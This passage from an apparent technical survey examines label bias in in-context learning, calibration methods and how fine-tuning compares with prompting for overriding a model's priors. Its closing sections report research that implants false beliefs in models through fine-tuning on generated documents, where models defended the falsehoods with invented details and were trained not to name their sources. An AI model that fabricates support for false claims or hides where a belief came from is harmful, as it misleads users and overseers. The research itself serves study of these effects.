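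Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *When Context Misleads*, using examples that followed a false scientific or historical rule, presented as something like a personal theory. Models were supposed to ignore the rule and give the real answer. Among responses that matched either the real answer or the false rule, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the real answer 55% of the time, Kimi K3 45% and Gemini 3.5 Flash only 14%. Five of the six leading models tested followed the false rule more often than not, so contradicting examples can still override well-established knowledge in current models. The prompts also stated the false rule, but in tests on Qwen3 models, removing the examples restored far more real answers than removing the statement.

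Li and colleagues examined the internals of only one model, Qwen3-4B. In layers 33 to 35, they found neurons (single units within the MLPs) that favoured the false answer when the prompt contained examples. Resetting 50 of these neurons to the values they had without examples changed the odds between the two answers by only about 7%. The search covered only layers 24 to 35, so it could not have found a source in an earlier layer. The weights of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash are not public, so outside researchers can measure only those models' answers.

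## Correcting the model's preference for certain label words

Switching off attention heads or resetting neurons changes how a model computes its answer. Calibration is a simpler intervention that keeps the weights and the examples and changes only the output scores. The user estimates how strongly the model favours each label word whatever the input, then discounts the favoured words. (In statistics, "calibration" usually means making a model's confidence match its accuracy, which is a different goal.)

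### Dividing by the answer to an empty input

The best-known correction comes from *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), which found that GPT-3's few-shot accuracy was very unstable. Reordering the same four example film reviews could move the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 54.3% to 93.4%. The model favoured labels that were frequent in the examples or appeared near the end of the prompt, as well as label words that are common in pretraining text. On a dataset with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

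To measure the combined preference, the user keeps the prompt and its examples but replaces the query with an empty input such as "N/A". The user records the probability of each label word, divides later probabilities by these values, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

calibrated P(y | x, C) = [P(y | x, C) / P(y | "N/A", C)] / (sum of this ratio over all label words).

In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the prompt contained one negative and one positive review, followed by "N/A" in place of a review to classify. An unbiased model would have given each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. If the same model then gave a new review 55% for "Positive", that would be less than it gave "N/A", so correcting for the bias would change the predicted label to "Negative".

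| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| New review, original probabilities | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| After division | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| After rescaling | 0.43 | 0.57 |

The correction changes the predicted label from "Positive" to "Negative". With two labels, it is equivalent to raising the threshold for answering "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.618. For another prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.68 would have classified 94% of the reviews correctly.

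In its main tests, "Calibrate Before Use" estimated the model's bias by averaging its label probabilities for three inputs without content: "N/A", a placeholder for a missing word, and an empty text. Correcting for this bias raised the largest GPT-3's zero-shot accuracy on news topics from 43.9% to 73.9%. On film reviews with eight examples, it raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 54.0% to 82.0%, but the largest model stayed at about 95% because it had little bias to correct.

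Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* why such a simple correction can help so much. They gave GPT-2 XL four film reviews as examples and measured how often it gave a random positive review a higher "Positive" score than a random negative one. It typically did so more than 95% of the time, whatever the order and balance of the examples. Its classification scores were much lower and varied widely, because it put the cutoff between the labels in the wrong place even though it ranked the reviews well.

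Most of these methods assume that the labels are equally common. If 90% of the mushrooms in a test are edible, a model that usually answers "Edible" may have no bias to correct.

### Preferences that depend on the subject

An empty input such as "N/A" contains none of the words typical of the task. Suppose a model must decide from medical notes whether patients are sick or healthy. Medical language appears mostly in texts about illness, so ordinary clinical words may all push the model slightly towards "sick". The model might show no preference between the two labels when given "N/A" and still call most patients sick.

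Fei and colleagues call this domain-label bias. To measure it, they put together random words from the task's own texts to make strings as long as an average input. They average the model's label probabilities over 20 such strings, then divide the probabilities for each real input by that average, as Zhao and colleagues do with the probabilities for "N/A". Fifty unlabelled texts are enough to supply the words.

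In the hate-speech task from the first section, the model gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 and "neutral" 0.05 when the input was random words from the dataset, although the two labels were about equally common. If the model gives a new tweet 0.90 for "hate" and 0.10 for "neutral", dividing each by its random-word probability gives 0.95 and 2.0. After rescaling these to sum to 1, the calibrated answer is "neutral", with a probability of about 0.68.

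The next table gives average macro-F1 scores on three Twitter tasks with strong domain-label bias: hate speech, irony and offensive language. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score for each label, then averages those scores.

| Model | Examples | No calibration | "N/A" | Random words from the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0 | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J | 8 | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
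| GPT-J | 16 | 53.7 | 45.9 | 62.7 |
| GPT-3 | 0 | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3 | 8 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| GPT-3 | 16 | 48.0 | 49.8 | 63.1 |

Adding more examples did not remove the bias toward certain label words, and calibration with "N/A" often made results worse. Across 24 datasets, calibration with random task words improved macro-F1 by an average of 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3, and by up to 37% on the most biased tasks.

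Changing the label words also helps. When Fei and colleagues replaced "neutral" and "hate" with "X" and "Y", the domain-label bias disappeared. But the original words worked best after calibration, presumably because their meaning helps the model identify the task.

Newer models still have such preferences. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) tested 12 open models and found less bias in larger and instruction-tuned ones. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, "N/A" calibration raised accuracy on four sets of yes-no questions by 7 to 12 points but lowered it on four groups of multiple-choice exam questions by 10 to 14 points. Bhatt and Ivanova's own method measures the preference on 100 real questions whose correct answers are known and evenly split among the answer options. It raised the same model's accuracy on a reading-comprehension task from 59.0% to 87.9% and did almost no harm on the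 exam questions.

When Bhatt and Ivanova applied a correction to a different model or prompt format, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about one case in ten. A preference for a label word therefore depends on the combination of model, task and prompt, and users need to measure it again when any of these changes.

### Updating the estimate as examples arrive

The examples in a prompt can create a preference for one label. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B to judge whether answers to questions about videos were correct. When one of the four examples was labelled "Yes", the model accepted 58.0% of the answers on one dataset, close to the human rate of 56.5%. When three were labelled "Yes", it accepted 86.0%. The set with three also had a different mix of question types, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

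A user with a fixed prompt can balance the examples or measure the preference once. But some systems choose new examples for every query, and measuring the preference each time takes several extra runs of the model. The method from Tan and colleagues, Surprise Calibration, avoids these runs by using probabilities that the model already computes as it reads the examples. For example number j, with input xⱼ and label yⱼ,

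surpriseⱼ = −log P(yⱼ | xⱼ, the examples before j).

If the model gave the label a probability of 0.9, the surprise is 0.11, and if it gave 0.1, the surprise is 2.30. For each example, Tan and colleagues make a list with one number per label. The correct label gets its surprise, which is positive, and every other label gets the logarithm of its probability, which is negative. A small neural network reads these lists in order and produces an adjustment a(y) for each label:

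log calibrated score(y) = log P(y | x, C) + a(y).

An adjustment of 0.5, for instance, multiplies that label's probability by about 1.65 before any rescaling.

On eight datasets with three examples per query, the method raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 74.1% to 78.7% and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 77.4% to 81.0%. About half of the larger model's average gain came from one task, judging whether one sentence implies another. "N/A" calibration, repeated for every query, lowered the smaller model's average by 1.3 points and raised the larger one's by 0.8. *Batch Calibration* (2023), which estimates the preference from the model's predictions on a batch of unlabelled inputs, raised the smaller model's average by 2.4 points and the larger one's by 1.4.

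The size of the surprise seems to matter less than the method's name suggests. When Tan and colleagues kept only the plus and minus signs in the lists, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 88.9% on film reviews and rose from 76.3% to 77.0% on the sentence task. Much of the benefit may come from learning how the number and order of the labels affect the model. Training the small network requires labelled data beyond the examples in the prompt.

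### Preferences created by the content of the examples

Balanced labels do not guarantee a neutral prompt, because the example texts can also bias the model toward a label. In *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-J an article about a video game, which belonged under "technology". When most of the example texts sounded like business news, GPT-J labelled the article "business". With another set of examples that had the same labels in the same order but sounded more like sports news, it labelled the article "sports".

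Their correction uses the examples to measure this effect. It treats each example in turn as a query, with the remaining examples as the prompt, and records the label probabilities. It then repeats this with the words of the query shuffled, to capture the associations of individual words. With K examples, the divisor for each label is

(1/K) × sum over examples i of [λP(y | xᵢ, the others) + (1 − λ)P(y | shuffled xᵢ, the others)],

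where λ sets the balance between the two measurements and is usually 0.5.

With eight labelled examples, the calibration method tested by Jang and colleagues raised GPT-J's average macro-F1 on 27 datasets from 0.48 to 0.60. Calibrating with "N/A" gave 0.47, and calibrating with random task words gave 0.55. When they replaced the label words with arbitrary numbers, their method raised the score from 0.40 to 0.49, while "N/A" calibration lowered it to 0.34. The method also helped when they permuted the original labels so that the examples contradicted the model's pretrained associations, with relative gains of 19% for OPT models and 15% for Llama 2.

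The correction uses the same divisor for every query, so it adds no information about which inputs should get which label. It can reveal a mapping that the model has partly learned from the examples, but Jang and colleagues seem to overstate its effect when they describe it as helping models learn new mappings from inputs to labels.

### Why one correction per label cannot repair a cue

A wrong association with a single cue, such as an almond smell, affects only the inputs that contain the cue, but calibration applies the same correction to every mushroom. If a model assigns "Poisonous" a probability of 0.60 when the input is "N/A" (odds of 1.5 to 1), calibration divides the odds of "Poisonous" by 1.5 for every input. The table shows the effect of this correction, and of a much stronger one, on invented probabilities of "Poisonous".

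| Mushroom | Correct label | Original | Odds divided by 1.5 | Odds divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almond smell | Edible | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Foul smell | Poisonous | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| No smell | Edible | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Anise smell | Edible | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The ordinary correction fixes the label of the mushroom with no smell, which was just on the wrong side of the threshold, but it leaves the almond-smelling one labelled "Poisonous". A correction strong enough to change that label also makes the foul-smelling mushroom "Edible". No single divisor can get both of these right, because the model gives the almond-smelling mushroom a higher probability of "Poisonous" than the foul-smelling one, and the divisor doesn't change that order.

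Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* that many calibration methods amount to adding a constant to each label's log odds. If a model's ranking is mostly backwards and it gets only 30% of a two-label task right, moving the threshold this way may bring it to about 50% but not much further.

They therefore also learn a slope:

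corrected log odds = w × original log odds + b.

A negative w reverses the model's ranking. The method fits w and b without extra data by using some of the prompt's examples to predict the labels of the others. On a five-level sentiment task with eight examples, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 24% to 44%, while the other calibration methods reached about 25%. For "negative" against "very negative", the learned w was −0.19. This is close to zero, so the correction mostly ignored the model's ranking of these two labels and only slightly reversed it.

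A slope could help when the labels are fully reversed, but it depends only on the model's score, not on the smell. In the table, a negative slope would rank the almond-smelling mushroom as safer than the foul-smelling one, but it would also rank the harmless anise-smelling mushroom as the least safe.

Surprise Calibration makes the same adjustment for every mushroom when the prompt is fixed. It could get around this limit if the system chose similar examples for each query. The prompt for an almond-smelling mushroom would then include other almond-smelling mushrooms labelled "Edible", and the adjustment could differ from the one for a foul-smelling mushroom.

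### Comparing predictions from two sets of examples

Contrastive decoding makes a different correction for each input, even with a fixed prompt. In the version by Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Input-Label Mapping in In-Context Learning with Contrastive Decoding*, the model classifies each query twice. One prompt contains correctly labelled examples. The other has the same labels in the same order, but each label now follows an input from a different class. The final score for each label is

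z + α(z − z⁻),

where z is the model's score (before conversion to a probability) with the correct examples, z⁻ is its score with the mismatched ones, and α is usually 1. Any preference that both prompts share cancels out of the difference, which leaves the effect of pairing the inputs with the right labels. The formula then adds this effect to the original score, so the prior is outweighed at best and not removed.

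Suppose the correct examples give an almond-smelling mushroom a probability of 0.60 for "Poisonous" and the mismatched ones give 0.80. The odds are 1.5 and 4. With α = 1, the new odds are 1.5² / 4, or about 0.56. This is a probability of 0.36, so the answer changes to "Edible". The method only amplifies what the model learns from the examples, so if it learned nothing about almonds, both prompts would give about 0.80 and the answer would stay "Poisonous".

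Peng and colleagues tested six base models with up to 8 billion weights on seven tasks, with 16 examples. Average accuracy rose by about 2 to 3 points; Llama-3.1-8B, for example, went from 77.6% to 79.4%. For some models, much of the gain came from judging whether sentences are subjective or objective, where Qwen2-1.5B improved from 72.3% to 86.0%. Models in earlier experiments also followed reversed labels most readily on this task, so examples may have more influence on it than on other tasks.

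Llama-3.1-8B's average fell to 73.0% when the second prompt contained no examples, which meant the formula subtracted the model's zero-shot scores. Those scores contain the whole prior, including its correct associations, and on these ordinary tasks most of the associations were probably correct. Peng and colleagues did not test labels that contradict the prior, so their results do not establish how well the method would correct a strong false belief about one cue.

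## Fine-tuning compared with examples in the prompt

Fine-tuning can change a wrong association between almonds and poison in the model's weights, whereas calibration and contrastive decoding leave it there. In fine-tuning, the model predicts the label of a training case, and the training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct label more probable.

The size of the adjustment depends on how wrong the model was. Training usually minimises −log P(correct label). With two labels, the slope of this quantity is

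d(−log P(correct label)) / d(log odds of the wrong label) = P(wrong label).

If a model gives "Poisonous" a probability of 0.90 for an edible mushroom that smells of almonds, the slope is 0.90. For a mushroom it classifies correctly with a probability of 0.97, the slope is 0.03. The cases that contradict the prior therefore change the weights most. Suppose each update lowers the log odds of "Poisonous" by half the current slope. Six updates would then bring the probability from 0.90 to just below 0.50.

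Those updates could come from six different mushrooms or from six passes over the same one. Repeated updates give a rare cue more influence than it would have as a single example in a prompt. But repeating one record adds no new evidence, and the model may memorise that record without learning anything about almonds in general.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains only two much thinner matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, two thin matrices of width 16 together contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original.

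### Training and prompting with the same examples

*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* compares three ways of using the same labelled examples: placing them in the prompt, fine-tuning on them one at a time, and doing both. The combined method fine-tunes the model on sequences of several examples followed by a new case, then includes training examples in the prompt at test time. The table shows average accuracy on 23 reasoning tasks for three sizes of Google's Gemma-2.

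| Weights | Labelled examples | Prompt only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 30 | 37.2% | 27.3% | 55.3% |
| 9 billion | 30 | 57.1% | 52.8% | 68.7% |
| 27 billion | 30 | 64.6% | 62.6% | 72.3% |
| 2 billion | about 150 | 37.6% | 50.7% | 67.5% |
| 9 billion | about 150 | 56.6% | 69.7% | 78.7% |
| 27 billion | about 150 | 64.2% | 72.6% | 81.8% |

With 30 examples, fine-tuning alone was slightly worse than prompting, but with 150 it was clearly better, because prompting gained almost nothing from the additional examples. The prompt-only figures use the best of several prompt lengths, so a poor choice of length can't explain prompting's lack of improvement.

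Fine-tuning had less of an advantage on 11 text-classification tasks with at most 100 examples each. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 82.5% with prompting, 82.6% with fine-tuning and 86.4% with both. Changing the weights may add little when a model's associations are mostly right for the task, as they probably were here.

The same study includes the navigation task with swapped answers mentioned earlier, in which the model reads a list of steps and says whether they lead back to the starting point. Prompting Gemma-2 27B with examples failed on this task. Fine-tuning worked much better, and fine-tuning with examples in the prompt worked best.

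With fewer than ten examples, however, the ranking was misleading. Fine-tuning alone scored higher because the model was still close to guessing, which gives about 50%. With examples in the prompt, the model could solve the puzzle but gave the ordinary answer, so it scored below 50%.

Both fine-tuning methods worked substantially better when an instruction that all answers were flipped was added in both training and testing. In earlier experiments by Kossen and colleagues, similar instructions stopped helping plain pretrained models once the prompt contained many examples. Fine-tuning may have taught Gemma to apply the instruction, whereas those models were never trained to do so.

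This is good evidence that fine-tuning can override a prior that examples in the prompt do not override. But the study did not test the harder task of correcting one cue while leaving the others unchanged.

### Rare categories in generated records

*Categorical Prior Lock-in* (Pelusi, Braghin and Trombetta, 2026) makes the stronger claim that only weight updates, not examples in a prompt, can change a model's prior over categories. The paper tested generation rather than classification, asking two 7-billion-weight models to write realistic credit-card records that included the cardholder's job, the type of purchase and whether the transaction was fraudulent.

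The researchers measured how far the proportions of the generated categories were from the real ones using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of proportions. It is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if the generated and real data share no categories. The researchers trained the LoRA models on 10% or 50% of the real data and gave them no examples in the prompt.

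| Model and method | Job | Type of purchase | Gender | Invalid outputs | Frauds per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, no examples | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 1.2% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, ten examples | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.01% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, LoRA on 10% | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0% | 12 |
| Qwen2.5, LoRA on 50% | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0% | 14 |
| Mistral, no examples | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 3.6% | 0 |
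| Mistral, ten examples | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 1.3% | 0 |
| Mistral, LoRA on 10% | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 41% | 5 |
| Mistral, LoRA on 50% | – | – | – | 100% | – |

LoRA was far better at matching the real categories, although even the best model produced only 14 frauds per 10,000 records, compared with 58 in the real data. LoRA also made Mistral unreliable, and after training on half the data, Mistral produced no valid records in 1,000 attempts. Qwen did not have this problem, so it depends on the model and perhaps on the training settings.

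The results for prompting do not support such a strong conclusion, because no prompt contained more than ten examples. The data include 494 jobs, and the most common accounts for only 0.75% of records. If every prompt contained the same ten records, a program that only repeated their jobs could not get the distance below about 0.93, even with no prior. The scores of 0.95 and 0.98 are not much worse. Ten randomly chosen records also have only about a 6% chance of including a fraud. The LoRA models, by contrast, learned from at least a tenth of the dataset.

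The gender results also contradict the idea that the prior is fixed. Both models came closer to the real proportions with no examples than with ten, so the examples changed the output but made it less accurate. A small, unrepresentative sample could have caused this.

Pelusi and colleagues also checked whether LoRA had made the models memorise their training data. They divided the average distance from a generated record to the nearest real one by the average distance between neighbouring real records. A ratio below 1 means that generated records are closer to real ones than real ones are to each other, which can be a sign of memorisation. The ratio was 0.87 and 0.86 for the two Qwen versions and 0.95 for Mistral, while every prompt-based method scored above 1.

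These ratios suggest mild memorisation. Near-exact copies made up at most 0.10% of the output after LoRA fine-tuning, no more than when Qwen had ten examples in its prompt. A hospital that fine-tunes a classifier on patients' notes would still need to consider the risk of memorisation before sharing the model.

### Training models to follow arbitrary labels

A developer can also use fine-tuning to make a model follow examples in the prompt more closely on tasks that were not in the training data. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* did this with 22 classification datasets. Wei and colleagues removed the instructions from the training prompts and replaced the label words with arbitrary ones from a set of about 30,000 numbers, words and strings of letters, so the model could learn what each label meant only from the 2 to 10 examples per label in the prompt.

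They then tested the models on other datasets, with four examples per label. The table shows average accuracy across 11 tasks before and after symbol tuning, and the improvement with reversed labels on the two-label tasks.

| Model | Usual labels, with instructions | Arbitrary labels, no instructions | Gain with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 63.9% → 57.6% | 44.2% → 52.8% | 26.5 points |
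| Flan-PaLM 62B | 74.3% → 75.5% | 50.5% → 60.3% | 33.7 points |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 82.2% → 84.4% | 58.1% → 63.6% | 34.0 points |

The training data contained no reversed labels, so the large gains must come from a more general tendency to follow the examples. But the models had started far below 50%, and even after these gains they did no better than guessing on average. They clearly overrode the prior on only some datasets, again including the subjectivity task. However, these prompts contained only eight examples, and other models were still improving at that number.

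The smallest model became worse at ordinary tasks, perhaps because symbol tuning had weakened useful associations along with harmful ones. Increasing the proportion of symbol-tuning data to ordinary instruction data made models of every size better at following reversed labels. A developer might therefore have to choose between a small model that follows unusual labels and one that does well with ordinary labels.

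A user with labelled data for one task may get better results by training on that task. On the same 11 tasks, Gemma-2 27B reached 86.4% after fine-tuning with examples in the prompt, compared with 84.4% for the symbol-tuned model with 540 billion weights. Gemma had the advantage of 50 to 100 labelled cases per task.

*Spoken Language Understanding on Unseen Tasks With In-Context Learning* (2025) applies the idea to speech, replacing class names such as "positive" with symbols such as "alpha". Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a similar approach for factual statements. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on articles, textbook passages and other documents about thousands of invented facts. Each document followed a prompt stating the fact that the document presented as true. They then put new false facts in the prompt and asked the model questions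 about them.

An answer met the study's standard for believing the new fact only if it relied on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. The original model's answers met this standard 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The original model often used the fact but said where it had come from, so part of the rise came from training the model not to name its source. Whether the model names its source would make no difference for a classifier that outputs a single label.

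### Choosing the examples for training prompts

Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model worse at using examples in the prompt. This matters if the labels change later and the user wants to correct the fine-tuned model with a few new examples. A common remedy is to fine-tune the model on prompts that contain examples, but *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) found that the success of this method depends on which examples the prompts contain.

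They fine-tuned four models with up to 8 billion weights on translation, writing database queries and converting requests into a formal language. They did not test classification. In translation, when the training prompts contained randomly chosen examples, the models learned the task but made little use of a closely related example in the prompt. Given such an example, they did worse than models fine-tuned without examples in the prompt. When the training prompts always contained the most similar examples available, the models used related examples well but did worse when there were none, and they were more likely to copy outputs regardless of the input.

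Both failures have a simple explanation. Random examples seldom help with the new case, so training favours ignoring them. If the examples are always very similar to the new case, copying from them often produces nearly the right answer, so training does less to teach the model the task itself or how to check which example is relevant.

Malu and colleagues therefore mixed training prompts that contained random examples, the most similar examples, or one similar example among random ones. In some prompts, they also replaced an example with a paraphrase of the new input and its correct output. The resulting models did well whether or not the prompt contained a closely related example. Removing the paraphrases reduced accuracy when a very similar example was available, while removing the real similar examples reduced it when the available examples were moderately similar.

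To measure copying, the researchers shuffled the outputs so that every example had the wrong one. One of the examples was a paraphrase of the test sentence. A model that copies from the most similar example should give the output now attached to the paraphrase, while a model that copies blindly might give any of the others. But one of those others is the correct translation, so a model that translates well without using the examples also gets a higher copying score. This makes the copying score less reliable than the accuracy results.

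In the mushroom task, random selection would probably cause the first problem. A training prompt with five random records has only about a 23% chance of including one that smells of almonds, so the model would have to rely on its weights to classify most almond-smelling mushrooms. Deliberately including another almond-smelling mushroom in some of the prompts should help, though no one has tested this on classification.

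### New false cues from the training data

Fine-tuning can also teach a model new wrong associations. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, studied reviews in which a topic coincided with a particular rating. If most reviews that mention food are positive, a model may learn to treat any mention of food as praise. Because the cue is the topic rather than a single word, a model that learned it from burger reviews could also read a complaint about a Thai steak as positive.

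Their measure compares accuracy on reviews that mention the topic with accuracy on those that don't. For two labels,

bias = (accuracy difference on positive reviews) − (accuracy difference on negative reviews).

If mentioning music raises accuracy on positive film reviews by 6 points and lowers it on negative ones by 6, the bias is 12 points. The small model DistilBERT had a 12.1-point bias for music after training on a standard film-review dataset that nobody had altered to create the bias. Overall accuracy can hide the bias because extra correct answers on positive reviews partly offset the errors on negative ones.

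Zhou and colleagues then exaggerated the pattern in a set of restaurant reviews by removing those that mentioned food but weren't positive. DistilBERT's bias for food rose from −0.7 to 14.9 points, and its accuracy on reviews that mentioned food fell from 74.1% to 58.1%. The bias of Llama 2 7B, a larger model trained with LoRA, rose only from 3.0 to 3.7 points, but its accuracy on those reviews still fell by about 10 points.

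Biased examples in a prompt had a milder effect on GPT-3.5. Eight examples with the same pattern raised its bias for food from 0.7 to 3.2 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a few examples are not enough to create a strong shortcut. This may be true, but they compared different models, and GPT-3.5's bias increased more than the fine-tuned Llama's. The evidence that fine-tuning is riskier comes mainly from DistilBERT.

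Zhou and colleagues had ChatGPT add the topic to training reviews with the under-represented label, for example by adding a complaint about poor food choices to a negative review of a zoo. Across eight topics, this lowered DistilBERT's average bias from 4.9 to 2.7 points. Hiding the ten words most closely linked to each topic lowered it only to 4.4, presumably because reviewers can mention food or music in many other ways.

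Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used the same restaurant reviews in a stricter test in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on data where reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings and all others had middling or low ones. The fine-tuned model did badly on test data with the opposite pattern, as a model that relied on ambiance would. Telling the model at test time that any review could have any rating made little difference.

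Their remedy was to state the false cue in the training prompt, as an instruction to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambiance, and to remove the instruction for the test. The best version recovered most of the lost accuracy, while instructions about an irrelevant topic worked much less well. This is probably because the model already predicts a high rating when the instruction is in the prompt, so by the formula at the start of this section, the label changes the weights little. The instructions that changed the original model's ratings most also gave the best protection (a correlation of 0.90), which supports this explanation.

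This method requires the user to know what the false cue is. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, tried to find it from the weight changes alone. They first fine-tune a model normally with LoRA. An incidental feature that all the training texts share pushes the weights in the same direction every time, so it should dominate the total change. They represent that direction by the matrix uvᵀ, restart training from the original model, and replace each gradient g (the weight change that a training case calls for) with

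g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ,

where ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ measures how much of g lies in that direction. The original weights keep whatever they already contained, and training can't add to it in this direction.

In one test, training on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit users shifted a model's answers to the right on unrelated political topics. The method reduced the shift by more than half and also improved the model's financial advice. But its mathematical guarantee holds only if the task is varied and an incidental feature affects the weights much more strongly than the task does. A simple classifier may meet neither condition. In the mushroom task, the strongest shared direction could be the correct lesson about smells, in which case the method would prevent the model from learning it.

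### Whether fine-tuning erases the old association

High accuracy on test data that resemble the training data does not show whether the old association is gone. Light fine-tuning on counting and acronyms improved accuracy on problems whose answers were absent from the training data, but these were the same kinds of problem the model had trained on. The fine-tuned clinical model still reported drug use far too often for patients who smoked and drank, even in notes from the same collection as its training data.

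The most direct evidence comes from experiments that replaced true beliefs with false ones. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false statements, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F. They compared the most persuasive of 20 prompts with LoRA fine-tuning on 40,000 generated documents per statement, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Both methods worked in ordinary use. For example, the models applied the false baking temperature when they wrote code for an oven or estimated a bakery's maintenance costs.

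The difference appeared when the researchers challenged the models. They told the models to answer from common sense and first principles, asked them to find errors in a text that assumed the false statement, and had another model argue against the statement for four turns. Beliefs that came from prompts often collapsed, but those from fine-tuning mostly survived, and some models defended them with invented details.

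Fine-tuning was less successful with statements that contradicted basic knowledge, overriding the old belief in some contexts without erasing it. After training on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used this law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Its internal representations of such claims also still differed from those of true statements.

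Sutradhar and Roger found a similar difference between training on one fact and training a model to accept any fact in its prompt. Models trained on the particular fact were more likely to stand by their answer after a user questioned it twice. The researchers also decoded the middle layers to see how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. These words were common when the original model processed a false fact, but in the model trained to accept facts from its prompt, they were about as rare for false facts as for true ones. The old knowledge was therefore hard to detect inside this model, even though its answers were easier to change.

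A belief about the smell of mushrooms is probably closer to the cake example than to the law of gravity, so fine-tuning might replace it fairly thoroughly. But Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents were important for making a belief carry over to new situations, and mushroom records in one fixed format, each with a one-word label, vary very little. The model might learn that almond-smelling entries in this format are edible and still warn a user who describes the same mushroom in an ordinary sentence.

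LoRA leaves the original matrix W unchanged and adds other matrices to it. The added matrices can cancel W's effect on the training data, but they may not do so for very different inputs. Removing them restores the original model exactly.

Erasing the association completely would not always be desirable, either. An almond smell can be a sign of cyanide, and a model that had lost this association would be more dangerous outside the mushroom task. A good test of fine-tuning would therefore include questions about almond-smelling mushrooms, in several formats, and questions about an almond smell in a chemical laboratory. Fine-tuning should change the answers about mushrooms but not those about the laboratory.
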